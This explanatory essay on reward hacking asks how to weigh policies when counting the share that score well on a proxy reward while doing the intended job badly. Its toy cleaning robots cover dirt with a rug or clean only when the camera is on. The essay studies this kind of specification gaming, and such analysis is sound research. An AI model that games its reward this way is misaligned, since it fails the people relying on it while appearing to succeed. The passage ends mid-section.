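# Which measure to use when counting reward exploits: policies, functions, parameters or programs

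## What is an exploit fraction, and why does it depend on a measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each action a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next, and its return is the total reward it collects. Designers can rarely write down a reward that captures everything they want, so they train on an approximation, called the proxy. Some policies get a high proxy return while doing the intended job badly, and an exploit fraction is the share of possible policies that do this. The fraction depends on how much each policy counts, and there is more than one defensible way to decide that.

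The standard example is a hypothetical office-cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It earns reward for not seeing any mess, so it shuts its eyes or covers the mess with something opaque. The paper explains that a designer would settle for such a reward because a proper inspection of the office is impractical to repeat at every training step, while a check for visible dirt is easy.

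Each policy has two returns. Its proxy return is its score under the reward it trains on, and its true return is its score under the reward the designers meant. The two can move together for a while and then diverge. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised proxies at various distances from a true reward, with increasing pressure, in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell. That share gives the odds that optimising a proxy of this kind eventually lowers the true return, but it doesn't measure how much of the policy space is bad.

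### Why anyone would want the share

A simpler question is whether a given proxy has any exploits at all. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show that the answer is nearly always yes. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If policies can choose actions at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Because almost every proxy fails this test, it can't distinguish a proxy with one obscure loophole from a proxy that nearly any behaviour satisfies. Skalse and colleagues leave to future work the question of when a hackable proxy might still be safe "in a probabilistic or approximate sense". An exploit fraction is one way to quantify that kind of safety.

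The exploit fraction matters because it affects how much optimisation it takes to find an exploit. If exploits are common among policies that score well, training will find them even without a strong optimiser, but if they are very rare, a weak optimiser might never find one. Researchers have recently defended both views.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an easy case in a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt, a bin, and a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. Covering takes one action once the robot stands on the dirt, while honest disposal requires it to pick up the dirt, find the bin and drop the dirt there. A network that Osei trained on the sensor reward alone ended up covering two patches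 and delivering none. Osei describes covering as "trivially reachable by random exploration", but the same paper reports that random exploration gave too little signal to learn either route until Osei added a bonus for moving towards the dirt. The result also comes from a single fixed layout.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe the reverse, where serious harm takes skill. A humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialised network falls over and lies there. A coding agent acting at random on an energy grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. However, Marklund and colleagues are writing about catastrophes, and they regard most known reward hacking as benign. Random behaviour is also safe under the conditions of their theorems, but they did not measure its safety. Their paper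 gives a coherent account of how the worst exploits could be rare, but it does not provide evidence that exploits in general are rare.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies the same question in language models, using an experiment in which one model trains on the verdicts of another that acts as judge. The experimenters recorded how exposed each loophole in the judge was before training, then compared this with how much exploitation of that loophole rose over 300 training steps.

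An exploit fraction describes the whole space of policies from which training picks one, whereas the cheating rates that companies and newspapers publish describe how often one finished model cheats. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports such rates from the AI security company Gray Swan, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the rates of two sibling DeepSeek models on identical tasks and finds substantially more reward hacking in the one that went through reinforcement learning.

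### A robot with sixteen policies

Nobody can list that space for a real system, but it can be listed for a small enough robot. Suppose a cleaning robot observes two bits: d, which is 1 if there is dirt, and c, which is 1 if a camera is on. The four possible observations are equally frequent, and the robot's actions don't affect which one comes next. On each observation, the robot either cleans or does nothing.

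A deterministic policy fixes one action for each observation. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives the general count: with m actions and n states there are mⁿ such policies. Here that is 2⁴, or 16. (Skalse and colleagues use a cousin of this robot, with three rooms to clean or skip and so eight policies.)

The proxy subtracts 1 whenever the robot leaves dirt in view of the camera and a small penalty e each time it cleans. The true reward subtracts the same amounts, and also subtracts 1 for dirt left outside the camera's view. The return is the sum over the four observations, each counted once. Averaging instead would divide every return by four, which would not change any comparison. Because e is below 1/4, a robot that cleans on all four observations loses less in total than it would for leaving one visible patch of dirt.

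The intended policy is "clean if d", or "d" for short. It cleans twice and leaves no dirt, so its proxy and true returns are both −2e. No policy has a higher true return, because failing to clean after either dirty observation incurs a penalty of 1, and cleaning a clean floor only lowers the return.

Four of the sixteen policies have a proxy return of at least −2e. Any such policy must clean when there is dirt and the camera is on, because failing to do so lowers the proxy return by 1, which is more than 2e. That rules out eight policies. The other eight differ only in what they do on the remaining three observations. Their proxy return is −e times the number of observations on which they clean, so a policy that reaches −2e can clean on at most one of those three. There is one way to clean on none of them and there are three ways to clean on one, which makes four policies.

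| Clean if | Observations on which the robot cleans | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | dirt with camera on; dirt with camera off | −2e | −2e |
| d and c | dirt with camera on | −e | −1 − e |
| c | dirt with camera on; no dirt with camera on | −2e | −1 − 2e |
| d equals c | dirt with camera on; no dirt with camera off | −2e | −1 − 2e |

These four policies are the high scorers, meaning that their proxy return is at least that of the intended policy, which is itself one of the four. An exploit is a high scorer whose true return is lower than the intended policy's. "d and c", "c" and "d equals c" are all exploits, since each leaves the hidden dirt uncleaned. "d and c" is the obvious cheat, because it cleans up dirt only when the camera is on. "d equals c" cleans up visible dirt but, when the camera is off, scrubs only floors that are already clean. Nobody would design this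 policy, but its proxy return equals the intended policy's.

A policy can be bad without being an exploit. The robot that never cleans has a true return of −2, worse than any of the three exploits, but its proxy return is −1, and training on the proxy would push it away from never cleaning. The robot that cleans on every observation except hidden dirt neglects the same patch as the exploits, but its proxy return of −3e is below the threshold, so it isn't an exploit either.

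Two choices in this definition could have been made differently. One is how low the true return has to be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) discusses cases where optimising a proxy yields mediocre but not obviously bad results, and notes that there is little earlier work on where to draw the line. Our definition draws it by stipulation at the true return of the intended policy. This causes no problems in the toy example, because every exploit falls short of the intended policy by more than 3/4 and there are no borderline cases. In a richer environment, a policy that did the job slightly less well than intended would count as an exploit, which seems wrong.

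The other choice is to include ties. Skalse and colleagues define hackability with strict inequalities, and under that definition only "d and c" conflicts with the intended policy, since "c" and "d equals c" tie with it on the proxy. But if two policies have the same proxy return, training on the proxy doesn't favor the right one. Near-ties also occur outside tiny examples. Osei wrote two policies by hand for the grid, one that always covers dirt and one that always delivers it, and ran both on 20 random layouts. Their average proxy scores were 24.0 and 23.9, but their true scores were 0 and 3.6.

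### From a list to a fraction

The list of high scorers is complete, and two people who accept the rewards and the definition can't disagree about it. They can still disagree about the exploit fraction, because a list of policies carries no weights. A measure supplies them. It is a rule that gives each set of policies a weight, with the weights of all policies adding up to 1. Writing w for the weight, there are two fractions one might want:

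exploit fraction among all policies = w(exploits) / w(all policies)

exploit fraction among high scorers = w(exploits) / w(high scorers)

Since w(all policies) is 1, the fraction among all policies is the weight of the exploits. This is the chance that a policy drawn at random according to the measure is an exploit. The fraction among high scorers is the chance that the policy is an exploit, given that it scores at least as well on the proxy as the intended policy.

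Two invented sets of weights show how much the exploit fraction can change. If "d" has weight 0.30 and each exploit has weight 0.01, exploits make up 3% of all policies and about 9% of high scorers. If "d" has weight 0.01 and each exploit has weight 0.10, exploits make up 30% of all policies and about 97% of high scorers. The rewards and the list of exploits are the same in both cases. Other weights can put the fraction among high scorers anywhere from 0 to 1.

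The two fractions can also differ widely. If "d" has weight 0.001 and each exploit 0.003, a random draw is an exploit less than 1% of the time, yet 90% of the high scorers by weight are exploits. An optimiser would have to search hard to find a high-scoring policy, and the one it found would probably be an exploit. Whether an optimiser must hunt for exploits or would meet them anyway is therefore two questions. The fraction among all policies is the chance of drawing an exploit with no selection, and the fraction among high scorers is the chance of getting one after selecting for a high proxy score.

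Even the fraction among high scorers applies only when the selection threshold is the intended policy's score. With any higher threshold, "d and c" is the only policy left, so the fraction is 1 under every measure that gives it any weight. An Alignment Forum article, *edge instantiation*, argues that something similar is typical of powerful optimisers: the highest-scoring solution tends to be a weird extreme, and a random pick from the acceptable solutions is a poor guide to it.

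Attempts to quantify optimisation depend on a measure in the same way. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed gauging how strongly a process has optimised by the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one it reached. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes gives a share of 2/8, or two bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky stated that this method needs both a ranking of the outcomes and a measure over them, and that counting is just one available measure when there are finitely many outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives how likely each outcome would be if nobody acted. A commenter on that post objected that figuring out the default distribution is "the entire problem, basically", and the same is true of choosing a measure for exploit fractions.

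It is also easy to pick a measure without noticing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an environment with six states and three actions, hence 3⁶ or 729 deterministic policies, and three proxies designed to produce poor behaviour. The best policies under those proxies lie at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. A percentile over a list of policies counts each policy once, which is already a choice of measure, though it may well be the right one.

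Three measures are serious candidates. The uniform count gives every deterministic policy the same weight. Parameter volume gives a policy the probability that a neural network with random parameters computes it. The parameters are drawn from a stated distribution, usually the one used to initialize training. Program weight gives a policy the probability that a randomly written program in a stated language computes it, so policies with short programs count most.

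## What does counting policies or functions uniformly measure?

For the cleaning robot, the uniform count gives each of the 16 policies a weight of 1/16. The three exploits therefore make up 3/16 of all policies (18.75%) and 3/4 of the four high scorers. Someone who drew policies at random, with replacement, would need four draws on average to get a high scorer, and that high scorer would be an exploit with probability 3/4.

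### Short paths get more weight

This robot's actions don't affect what it observes next. In most environments they do, and both cheating and doing the job properly can take several steps. Suppose there are n states with k actions in each, and the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Then there are kⁿ deterministic policies. A policy follows a given path through L different states if it takes the right action in each of them, and it can take any action in the other n − L. So kⁿ⁻ᴸ policies follow the path, which is a fraction k⁻ᴸ of all policies.

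That is also the chance that a robot acting at random takes the path, since it has to pick the right one of k actions L times in a row. With four actions, a 3-step exploit has weight 4⁻³, or 1/64, and a 10-step intended path has weight 4⁻¹⁰, about one in a million. The exploit therefore has 4⁷, or 16,384, times the weight of the intended path. If these are the only two ways to score well, the exploit fraction among high scorers is 16,384/16,385.

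Usually more than one path does the intended job, which narrows the gap. If the bin is five cells to the right and five cells up in an open grid, and the robot has ten steps, 252 routes reach it. A single 3-step exploit still has about 65 times the weight of all those routes combined.

Blind search can fail to find the exploit even when the ratio is large. A 20-step exploit outweighs a 27-step intended path by the same factor of 16,384, but its weight is less than one in a trillion. Osei's cleaning grid had a mild version of this problem, since random exploration alone wasn't enough to learn even the shorter route.

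The uniform count also stops matching random action when a path revisits a state, because a deterministic policy without memory must repeat its earlier action there. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) has an example in which the robot repeatedly descends a branching tree and ought to try one goal and then the other. Every deterministic memoryless policy takes the same branch each time, so it reaches at most one goal. The uniform count therefore gives no weight to a path that reaches both goals, although a robot acting at random would sometimes take one.

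Loops produce the opposite error. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Suppose such a circle passes through three states and the boat has four actions. Policies that circle make up 1/64 of all policies, however many laps they complete, whereas a boat that chose at random at every step would complete a hundred laps with probability 4⁻³⁰⁰. So the count describes an agent that picks a policy at random and then sticks to it. Exploits that repeat a short sequence of actions get much more weight than they would from step-by-step random action.

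Game theorists also distinguish choosing a whole plan at random from making an independent random choice at each decision. Kuhn's theorem, restated in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), shows that the two kinds of strategy can produce the same outcomes if the player has perfect recall. A memoryless robot that revisits states lacks perfect recall, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

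### Policies and behaviours

A policy is a table with an action for every state, including states the robot never reaches. A behaviour is what the robot does in the states it reaches. Many policies can share one behaviour because, as Skalse and colleagues note, changing a policy's action in a state the robot never reaches doesn't change how often the robot visits any state or takes any action. The policy's proxy and true returns also stay the same.

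For example, suppose a robot is standing on some dirt. It can cover the dirt with a rug, which ends the episode, or pick up the dirt. If it picks up the dirt, it can drop it again or carry it to the bin. At the bin, it can put the dirt in or tip it onto the floor. The proxy reward is 1 if no dirt is visible at the end. Three states with two actions each give eight policies but only four behaviours.

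| Behaviour | Number of policies | Share of policies | Share of behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| covers the dirt | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| picks it up and drops it | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| carries it and tips it out | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| puts it in the bin | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Four policies cover the dirt, because a robot that covers it never reaches the other two states and there are four ways to choose actions for those states. Exploits therefore make up 1/2 of all policies and 4/5 of the high-scoring ones, but 1/4 of all behaviours and 1/2 of the high-scoring ones.

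Merging policies with the same behaviour therefore removes the extra weight on short paths, which came entirely from the unused entries. In the earlier example with 3-step and 10-step paths, merging would lower the exploit fraction among high scorers from 16,384/16,385 to 1/2. If no policy can reach a state, such as a locked room, merging policies that differ only in that state's entry doesn't change the fraction, because the entry doubles the number of policies behind every behaviour.

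Counting behaviours measures how many different ways there are to cheat, while counting policies measures how likely a policy chosen uniformly at random is to cheat, so neither count is correct in general. The two counts agree for the sixteen-policy robot because it meets all four observations whatever it does, so each policy produces a different behaviour.

A uniform count also depends on how the environment's observations are written down, and merging doesn't fix this. Suppose the sixteen-policy robot can also see whether the walls are blue or white, which affects neither reward. It now has eight observations and 2⁸, or 256, policies. The intended policy cleans on four observations and has a proxy return of −4e. To score at least as high, a policy must clean on both observations of visible dirt and on at most two of the other six. There are 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 such policies, and 21 of them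 are exploits. Exploits therefore fall from 18.75% to 8.2% of all policies but rise from 75% to 95.5% of high scorers. Eighteen of the 21 exploits depend on the wall colour, for example by cleaning up hidden dirt only when the walls are blue. These are distinct behaviours, so they can't be merged.

### Which policies are on the list

The list so far includes only deterministic policies, but a robot could also clean with a probability of, for example, 70% when it receives some observation. Adding such policies changes the answers even before anyone chooses weights.

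Skalse and colleagues give a simple example of a robot that cleans a three-room house. The true reward is 1 for each clean room (attic, bedroom and kitchen), while the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. Over the eight deterministic policies, these rewards are unhackable, meaning that they never rank two policies in opposite orders. A policy that scores higher on the proxy leads by at least 1, and the other policy can make up at most 1 on the true reward by cleaning the kitchen. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so 90% of the time, gets 0.9 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so it ranks lower on the proxy but higher on the true reward.

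The same effect is behind the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that almost every pair of rewards is hackable once policies can randomise. The proof uses visit counts. For each state and action, a policy's visit count is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action:

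J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here J(π) is the return of policy π, R is the reward and F is the visit count. The formula is linear in F, so we can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and a reward as a direction in that space. A policy's return then depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The points for stochastic policies fill a solid region. If two rewards point in different directions, then from any point inside the region a small step can raise one return and lower the other. Because the region is solid, that step ends at another policy, and the two rewards give opposite rankings of the two policies.

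With a finite list, there are gaps between the points, so the small step may not end at a policy. Skalse and colleagues use this to show that a finite list allows an unhackable pair in which neither reward is constant and the two rankings differ. As any reward that separates some of the policies is gradually turned towards its opposite, the ranking stays the same at first. Eventually two policies that were ranked one above the other become tied. The reward at that moment ranks the policies differently from the original but hasn't reversed any pair.

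*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem, which fails if all the visit counts lie on a single line. In that case, all the policies become tied at the same moment, and the reward at that moment is constant on the list. This exception is narrow, but it covers every list of two policies.

Skalse and colleagues show that the result for stochastic policies still holds if we consider only those that score well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because each of these sets still contains a solid region. Considering only a few policies can avoid the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the definition to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired proxy, and derives that the repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to that pair. This guarantees that switching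 from one to the other is safe, but it doesn't cover other policies that training might pass through on the way.

The choice of list also affects the exploit fraction. If the sixteen-policy robot may randomise, a policy consists of four cleaning probabilities, one for each observation. The policies fill a four-dimensional cube, so volume is the natural replacement for a uniform count. With the cleaning penalty e set to 0.1, the high scorers fill about 0.46% of the cube. The intended policy is a single point with no volume, so exploits make up 100% of the high scorers by volume, compared with 75% in the deterministic count. Even if near misses didn't count as exploits, that share would barely change, because policies that clean up hidden dirt at least 90% of the time make up one ten-thousandth of the high scorers' volume.

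### Observations the proxy never scores

The main weakness of uniform counting appears when the proxy scores only part of the job. Suppose that the proxy doesn't score what the robot does on m of its observations, that the robot has two possible actions on each, and that the designers care which one it takes. Suppose also that only one choice of actions on the remaining observations scores as well as the intended policy. There are then 2ᵐ high scorers, one for each way of acting on the unscored observations. One of them is the intended policy and the rest are exploits, so the exploit fraction among high scorers is 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, or 1023/1024 when m = 10.

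The sixteen-policy robot becomes an example of this if the designers remove the cleaning penalty from the proxy but keep it in the true reward. The proxy then scores only visible dirt, which leaves three observations unscored. Eight policies score high, and seven of them are exploits.

The calculation doesn't depend on training, so the fraction is 1023/1024 whether the designers train a lookup table, which learns nothing about one observation from another, or a network that generalises well from the scored observations to the rest. It also doesn't measure how bad the exploits are. On average they take the wrong action on about five of the ten unscored observations, but ten of the exploits do so on only one.

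The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning rest on the same arithmetic. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of using the temperature, colour and smell of a bowl of oats to predict whether it will be tasty. Each feature has two values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. After six kinds have been tasted, there are four ways the remaining two could turn out. Any prediction about them is entirely right in one of the four cases, half right in two and entirely wrong in one, so its average error is 1/2. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the general result that, averaged over all probability distributions, no classifier can beat random guessing on points outside the training set.

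The tasted bowls correspond to the scored observations, and the other two to the unscored ones. But the theorem fixes the prediction and averages over possible truths, while the exploit count fixes the intended policy and averages over what the robot might do.

A no-free-lunch result also applies to exploit fractions. If a measure, uniform or not, gives the intended policy a share w of the total weight on the 2ᵐ high scorers, the exploit fraction among them is 1 − w. The shares of all 2ᵐ policies add up to 1, so if each policy is equally likely to be the one the designers intended, the average exploit fraction is 1 − 2⁻ᵐ under every measure. A measure can therefore give a fraction below this average for some intended policies only by giving one above it for others.

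*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that how well a learning algorithm generalises depends on how well it is aligned with the actual distribution of targets. Similarly, a measure that gives a low exploit fraction must put much of its weight on what the designers happen to want.

That doesn't make the uniform measure neutral. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an older criticism, that weighting all possible labelings equally assumes learning is impossible. If all labelings are equally likely, you can't learn anything about the next bowl from the ones you've tasted, however many there are. David Wolpert, who originated the theorems, defended the uniform distribution as the average case and argued that anyone who prefers another should justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform distribution also needs a justification, which Wolpert hasn't given.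 Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, go further and argue for a universal bias based on algorithmic information theory, which in effect favours simple patterns.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the stronger argument, and it applies directly to exploit fractions. A uniform count over policies assumes that the robot's behaviour on scored observations is independent of its behaviour on the others. For a trained network, that is an empirical claim and usually false. The same assumption would imply that networks can't generalise beyond their training data, and critics have parodied counting arguments by drawing that conclusion.

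### What the count is good for

Within these limits, a uniform count is exact and reproducible. Two people who agree on the rewards, the observations and the list of policies will get the same fraction, without training anything or choosing a network or programming language.

A uniform count can also turn hackability from a yes-or-no property into a quantity. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting the policies that the two rewards put in the wrong order, though they say this seems to require assumptions about how likely training is to encounter each policy. They want such a weighting partly because their definition treats all reversals alike. A complex behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return makes a pair of rewards hackable, even if training would almost never discover it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A uniform count gives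 a definite starting figure, though it doesn't supply realistic probabilities. The cleaning robot's sixteen policies form 120 pairs, and the proxy and true returns rank 27 of them (22.5%) in opposite orders.

Designers can use the count to compare proxies in the same environment. Removing the cleaning penalty from the proxy raised the number of high scorers from four to eight, so the weaker proxy leaves one more binary choice open. Uniform counting measures this kind of underspecification well because the count depends on the rewards, not on how the robot learns.

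The count is also the right measure for a blind search. If a program draws whole policies uniformly at random and keeps the first one that matches the intended policy's proxy return, the chance that it keeps an exploit is the fraction of exploits among all policies that match that return.

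## What changes when policies are weighed by parameter volume?

The blind search at the end of the last section drew whole policies at random. If it drew a neural network's weights at random instead, the probability of getting each policy would equal its parameter volume.

The argument for this measure comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018), which tries to explain why neural networks do well on data they haven't trained on. The paper defines the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with those parameters. For the sixteen-policy robot, a function assigns an action to each of the four observations, so it is the same as a deterministic policy.

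The map is many-to-one because a network has infinitely many parameter settings and the robot has only sixteen policies. A slight change to one weight usually leaves every action the same. In a network with hidden units, swapping two units in the same layer along with their connections also leaves every action the same. Each policy the network can compute therefore has its own region of parameter space, and these regions can differ enormously in size.

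### A robot with one threshold unit

The smallest network that could control the robot is a single threshold unit. The robot cleans if

w₁·d + w₂·c + b > 0

where d is 1 if there is dirt, c is 1 if the camera is on, w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a threshold term. Suppose all three parameters are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The total is b when there is no dirt and the camera is off, w₁ + b for hidden dirt, w₂ + b for a clean floor on camera, and w₁ + w₂ + b for visible dirt. A policy determines which of these totals are positive. For example, the intended policy "d" requires w₁ + b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be above zero and the other two to be below. Each condition puts the point (w₁, w₂, b) on one side of a plane through the origin, so the region for each policy is a cone with its tip at the origin. Every direction from the origin is equally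 likely under this Gaussian, so a cone's probability is the fraction of a sphere it covers (its solid angle).

Only fourteen of the sixteen policies have a cone. The first and last totals add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the middle two. The exploit "d equals c" would need the first and last totals to be positive and the middle two to be negative, which is impossible because the sums are equal. The opposite policy, which cleans when d and c differ, has no cone for the same reason.

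The cone for "d and c" has three faces, so it cuts a triangle out of the sphere, with angles of 120°, 35.26° and 35.26°. The area of a spherical triangle is proportional to the amount by which the sum of its angles exceeds 180°, and the whole sphere corresponds to 720°. The excess is 10.53°, so the triangle covers 1.46% of the sphere.

"Never clean" requires −b to be positive and larger than both weights. By symmetry, −b is the largest of the three numbers with probability 1/3. In 1/24 of all draws, it is the largest but all three are negative, which leaves 7/24, or 29.2%. Some of the remaining draws belong to "d and c" because w₁ + w₂ exceeds −b. Subtracting that policy's 1.46% leaves 27.7%.

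| Policy | Type | Uniform count | Parameter volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | intended | 6.25% | 4.79% |
| c | exploit | 6.25% | 4.79% |
| d and c | exploit | 6.25% | 1.46% |
| d equals c | exploit | 6.25% | 0 |
| never clean | low scorer | 6.25% | 27.7% |
| always clean | low scorer | 6.25% | 27.7% |
| the other ten | low scorers | 62.5% | 33.6% |

Weighting policies by parameter volume lowers exploits' share of all policies from 18.75% to 6.25%, and their share of high scorers from 75% to 56.6%. High scorers of any kind also become rarer, so a blind search needs about nine draws to find one, compared with four under the uniform count. This is because more than half of all random units either always clean or never clean, whatever their inputs.

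Losing "d equals c" would by itself lower the fraction among high scorers from 3/4 to 2/3. The rest of the drop comes from the small cone for "d and c". That policy requires each weight to be too small to trigger cleaning alone but the two together to be large enough, and few random draws meet all of these conditions. As a result, "d and c", the cheat a designer would worry about most, has less than a third of the intended policy's parameter volume, while "c", which ignores dirt entirely, has exactly as much as the intended policy.

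### The same unit with other details

These figures depend on choices that have nothing to do with the rewards. The table repeats the calculation for other versions of the unit.

| Version of the unit | Exploits among all policies | Exploits among high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian parameters, inputs 0 and 1 | 6.25% | 56.6% |
| the same, but c is 1 when the camera is off | 8.3% | 63.5% |
| Gaussian parameters, inputs −1 and +1 | 15.2% | 58.4% |
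| Gaussian weights, inputs 0 and 1, b fixed at 0 | 12.5% | 50% |
| parameters uniform between −1 and 1, inputs 0 and 1 | 6.25% | 60% |
| each parameter −1, 0 or 1, inputs 0 and 1 | 7.4% | 66.7% |

The last row is the easiest to check because there are only 27 settings of (w₁, w₂, b). The setting (1, 0, 0) gives "d", (0, 1, 0) gives "c" and (1, 1, −1) gives "d and c". No other setting gives a high scorer. Two of the three high scorers are exploits, so exploits have 2/27 of the total weight and 2/3 of the high scorers' weight.

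Coding the inputs as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 more than doubles the exploits' share of all policies. With 0 and 1, an input of 0 removes its weight from the total, while b counts on every observation, so the robot often does the same thing whatever it sees. With −1 and +1, all three parameters count equally on every observation. The share of "never clean" falls from 27.7% to 10.8%, and that of "d" rises from 4.79% to 10.8%. The intended policy's share grows too, so the exploits' fraction among high scorers hardly changes.

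Relabelling the camera bit has a larger effect on that fraction. If c is 1 when the camera is off, the obvious cheat becomes "d and not c", and its weight rises from 1.46% to 3.55%, even though the robot behaves identically. With inputs of −1 and +1, relabelling would make no difference, because flipping the sign of w₂ undoes it.

Fixing b at zero makes "d and c" impossible, because neither weight could be positive but their sum would have to be. "c" is then the only exploit left, and it has the same share of parameter volume as "d", 1/8. This is a small case of a theorem in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019). The theorem covers a threshold unit with n inputs of 0 or 1, no threshold term, and a weight distribution that doesn't change when any weight flips sign. The number of input combinations on which such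 a unit outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. Suppose the robot has two weights, and w₁ is larger in magnitude than w₂. If both are negative, the robot never cleans. If only w₂ is positive, it cleans on one observation, a clean floor on camera. If only w₁ is positive, it cleans on the two observations with dirt, and if both are positive, it cleans on three. The four sign patterns are equally likely, so the robot is equally likely to clean on zero, one, two or three observations.

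Each count has the same total weight, but individual functions have very different weights. With seven inputs, the unit can compute only one function that never outputs 1, and that function has weight 1/128. It can compute just seven functions that output 1 on exactly one combination, and these share 1/128, an average of 1/896 each. The functions that output 1 about half the time also share 1/128 for each count, but there are many more of them, so each has much less weight on average. Mingard and colleagues call this a bias towards low entropy, meaning towards functions whose outputs are nearly all the same.

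They also found that giving b a wider spread than the weights strengthens this bias, until half of all random units output 0 on every input. For the robot, widening the spread of b pushes the exploits' share of all policies towards zero. Their share of high scorers rises towards 63%, however, because "d and c" needs a negative b and is less rare when b is often large. So the same change can make exploits look less or more common, depending on which share one reports.

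Parameter volume does improve on the uniform count when the robot sees something irrelevant. In the last section, letting the robot see whether the walls are blue or white raised the uniform exploit fraction among high scorers from 75% to 95.5%. If the threshold unit gets a third weight for wall colour, and each parameter is again −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 settings. Five are high scorers and four of those are exploits, so the fraction rises from 66.7% to 80%. The rise is smaller because the unit can't compute most of the 21 exploits in the uniform count, and it ignores wall colour whenever that one weight is zero.

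### Networks with hidden layers

A threshold unit is an unusually weak network. Mingard and colleagues show that one hidden layer of 2ⁿ⁻¹ ReLU units, each of which outputs its total when that is positive and zero otherwise, can compute every function of n binary inputs. Two hidden units would therefore let the robot compute "d equals c". When a network can compute every function of its inputs, no policy is excluded, so any difference from the uniform count must come from the sizes of the policies' regions of parameter space.

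Valle Pérez and colleagues measured those sizes for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can compute almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings, recorded the function each produced, and ranked the functions by how often they appeared.

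The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function therefore has a weight of about 1%, compared with about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ under a uniform count. If the law holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because a function with a probability far below one in ten billion won't appear in ten billion draws. The curve fitted the observed part without any adjustable constants, and changing the parameter distribution made little difference to it.

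All the high-probability functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which, like the size of a compressed file, is low for strings with repeated patterns. Other measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

They had expected this from a result in algorithmic information theory. For a wide class of maps, including the parameter-function map, the probability of an output f obeys roughly

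P(f) ≤ 2^(−αK(f) + β)

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and α and β are constants that depend on the map. This is only an upper limit. It implies that complex functions must be rare but leaves open whether a given simple function is common. Valle Pérez and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove that a map is biased, only that any strong bias has to favour simple outputs. The sampling experiment supplies the evidence that there is a bias.

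Weighing policies by parameter volume could raise or lower the exploit fraction. A strong preference for simple functions lowers it if the intended policy is simpler than the exploits, as "clean if there is dirt" is simpler than cheats that depend on the wall colour. The same preference raises the fraction if the exploit is simpler. For example, a robot that is supposed to sort dirt by type but earns its reward for any empty floor has a short exploit and a long intended policy. Program weight, the third measure, is defined by this preference for simplicity.

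### How strong the preference has to be

The larger number of complex functions can offset a preference for simple ones. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so if each has probability 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions that are 100 bits more complex are collectively 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely, and a randomly drawn function will almost always be complex.

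Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found both cases in networks that differed only in the spread of their random weights. The networks again had seven binary inputs, but this time they had ten hidden layers of 40 units, each applying tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. When the weights are spread widely enough, these networks enter a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs.

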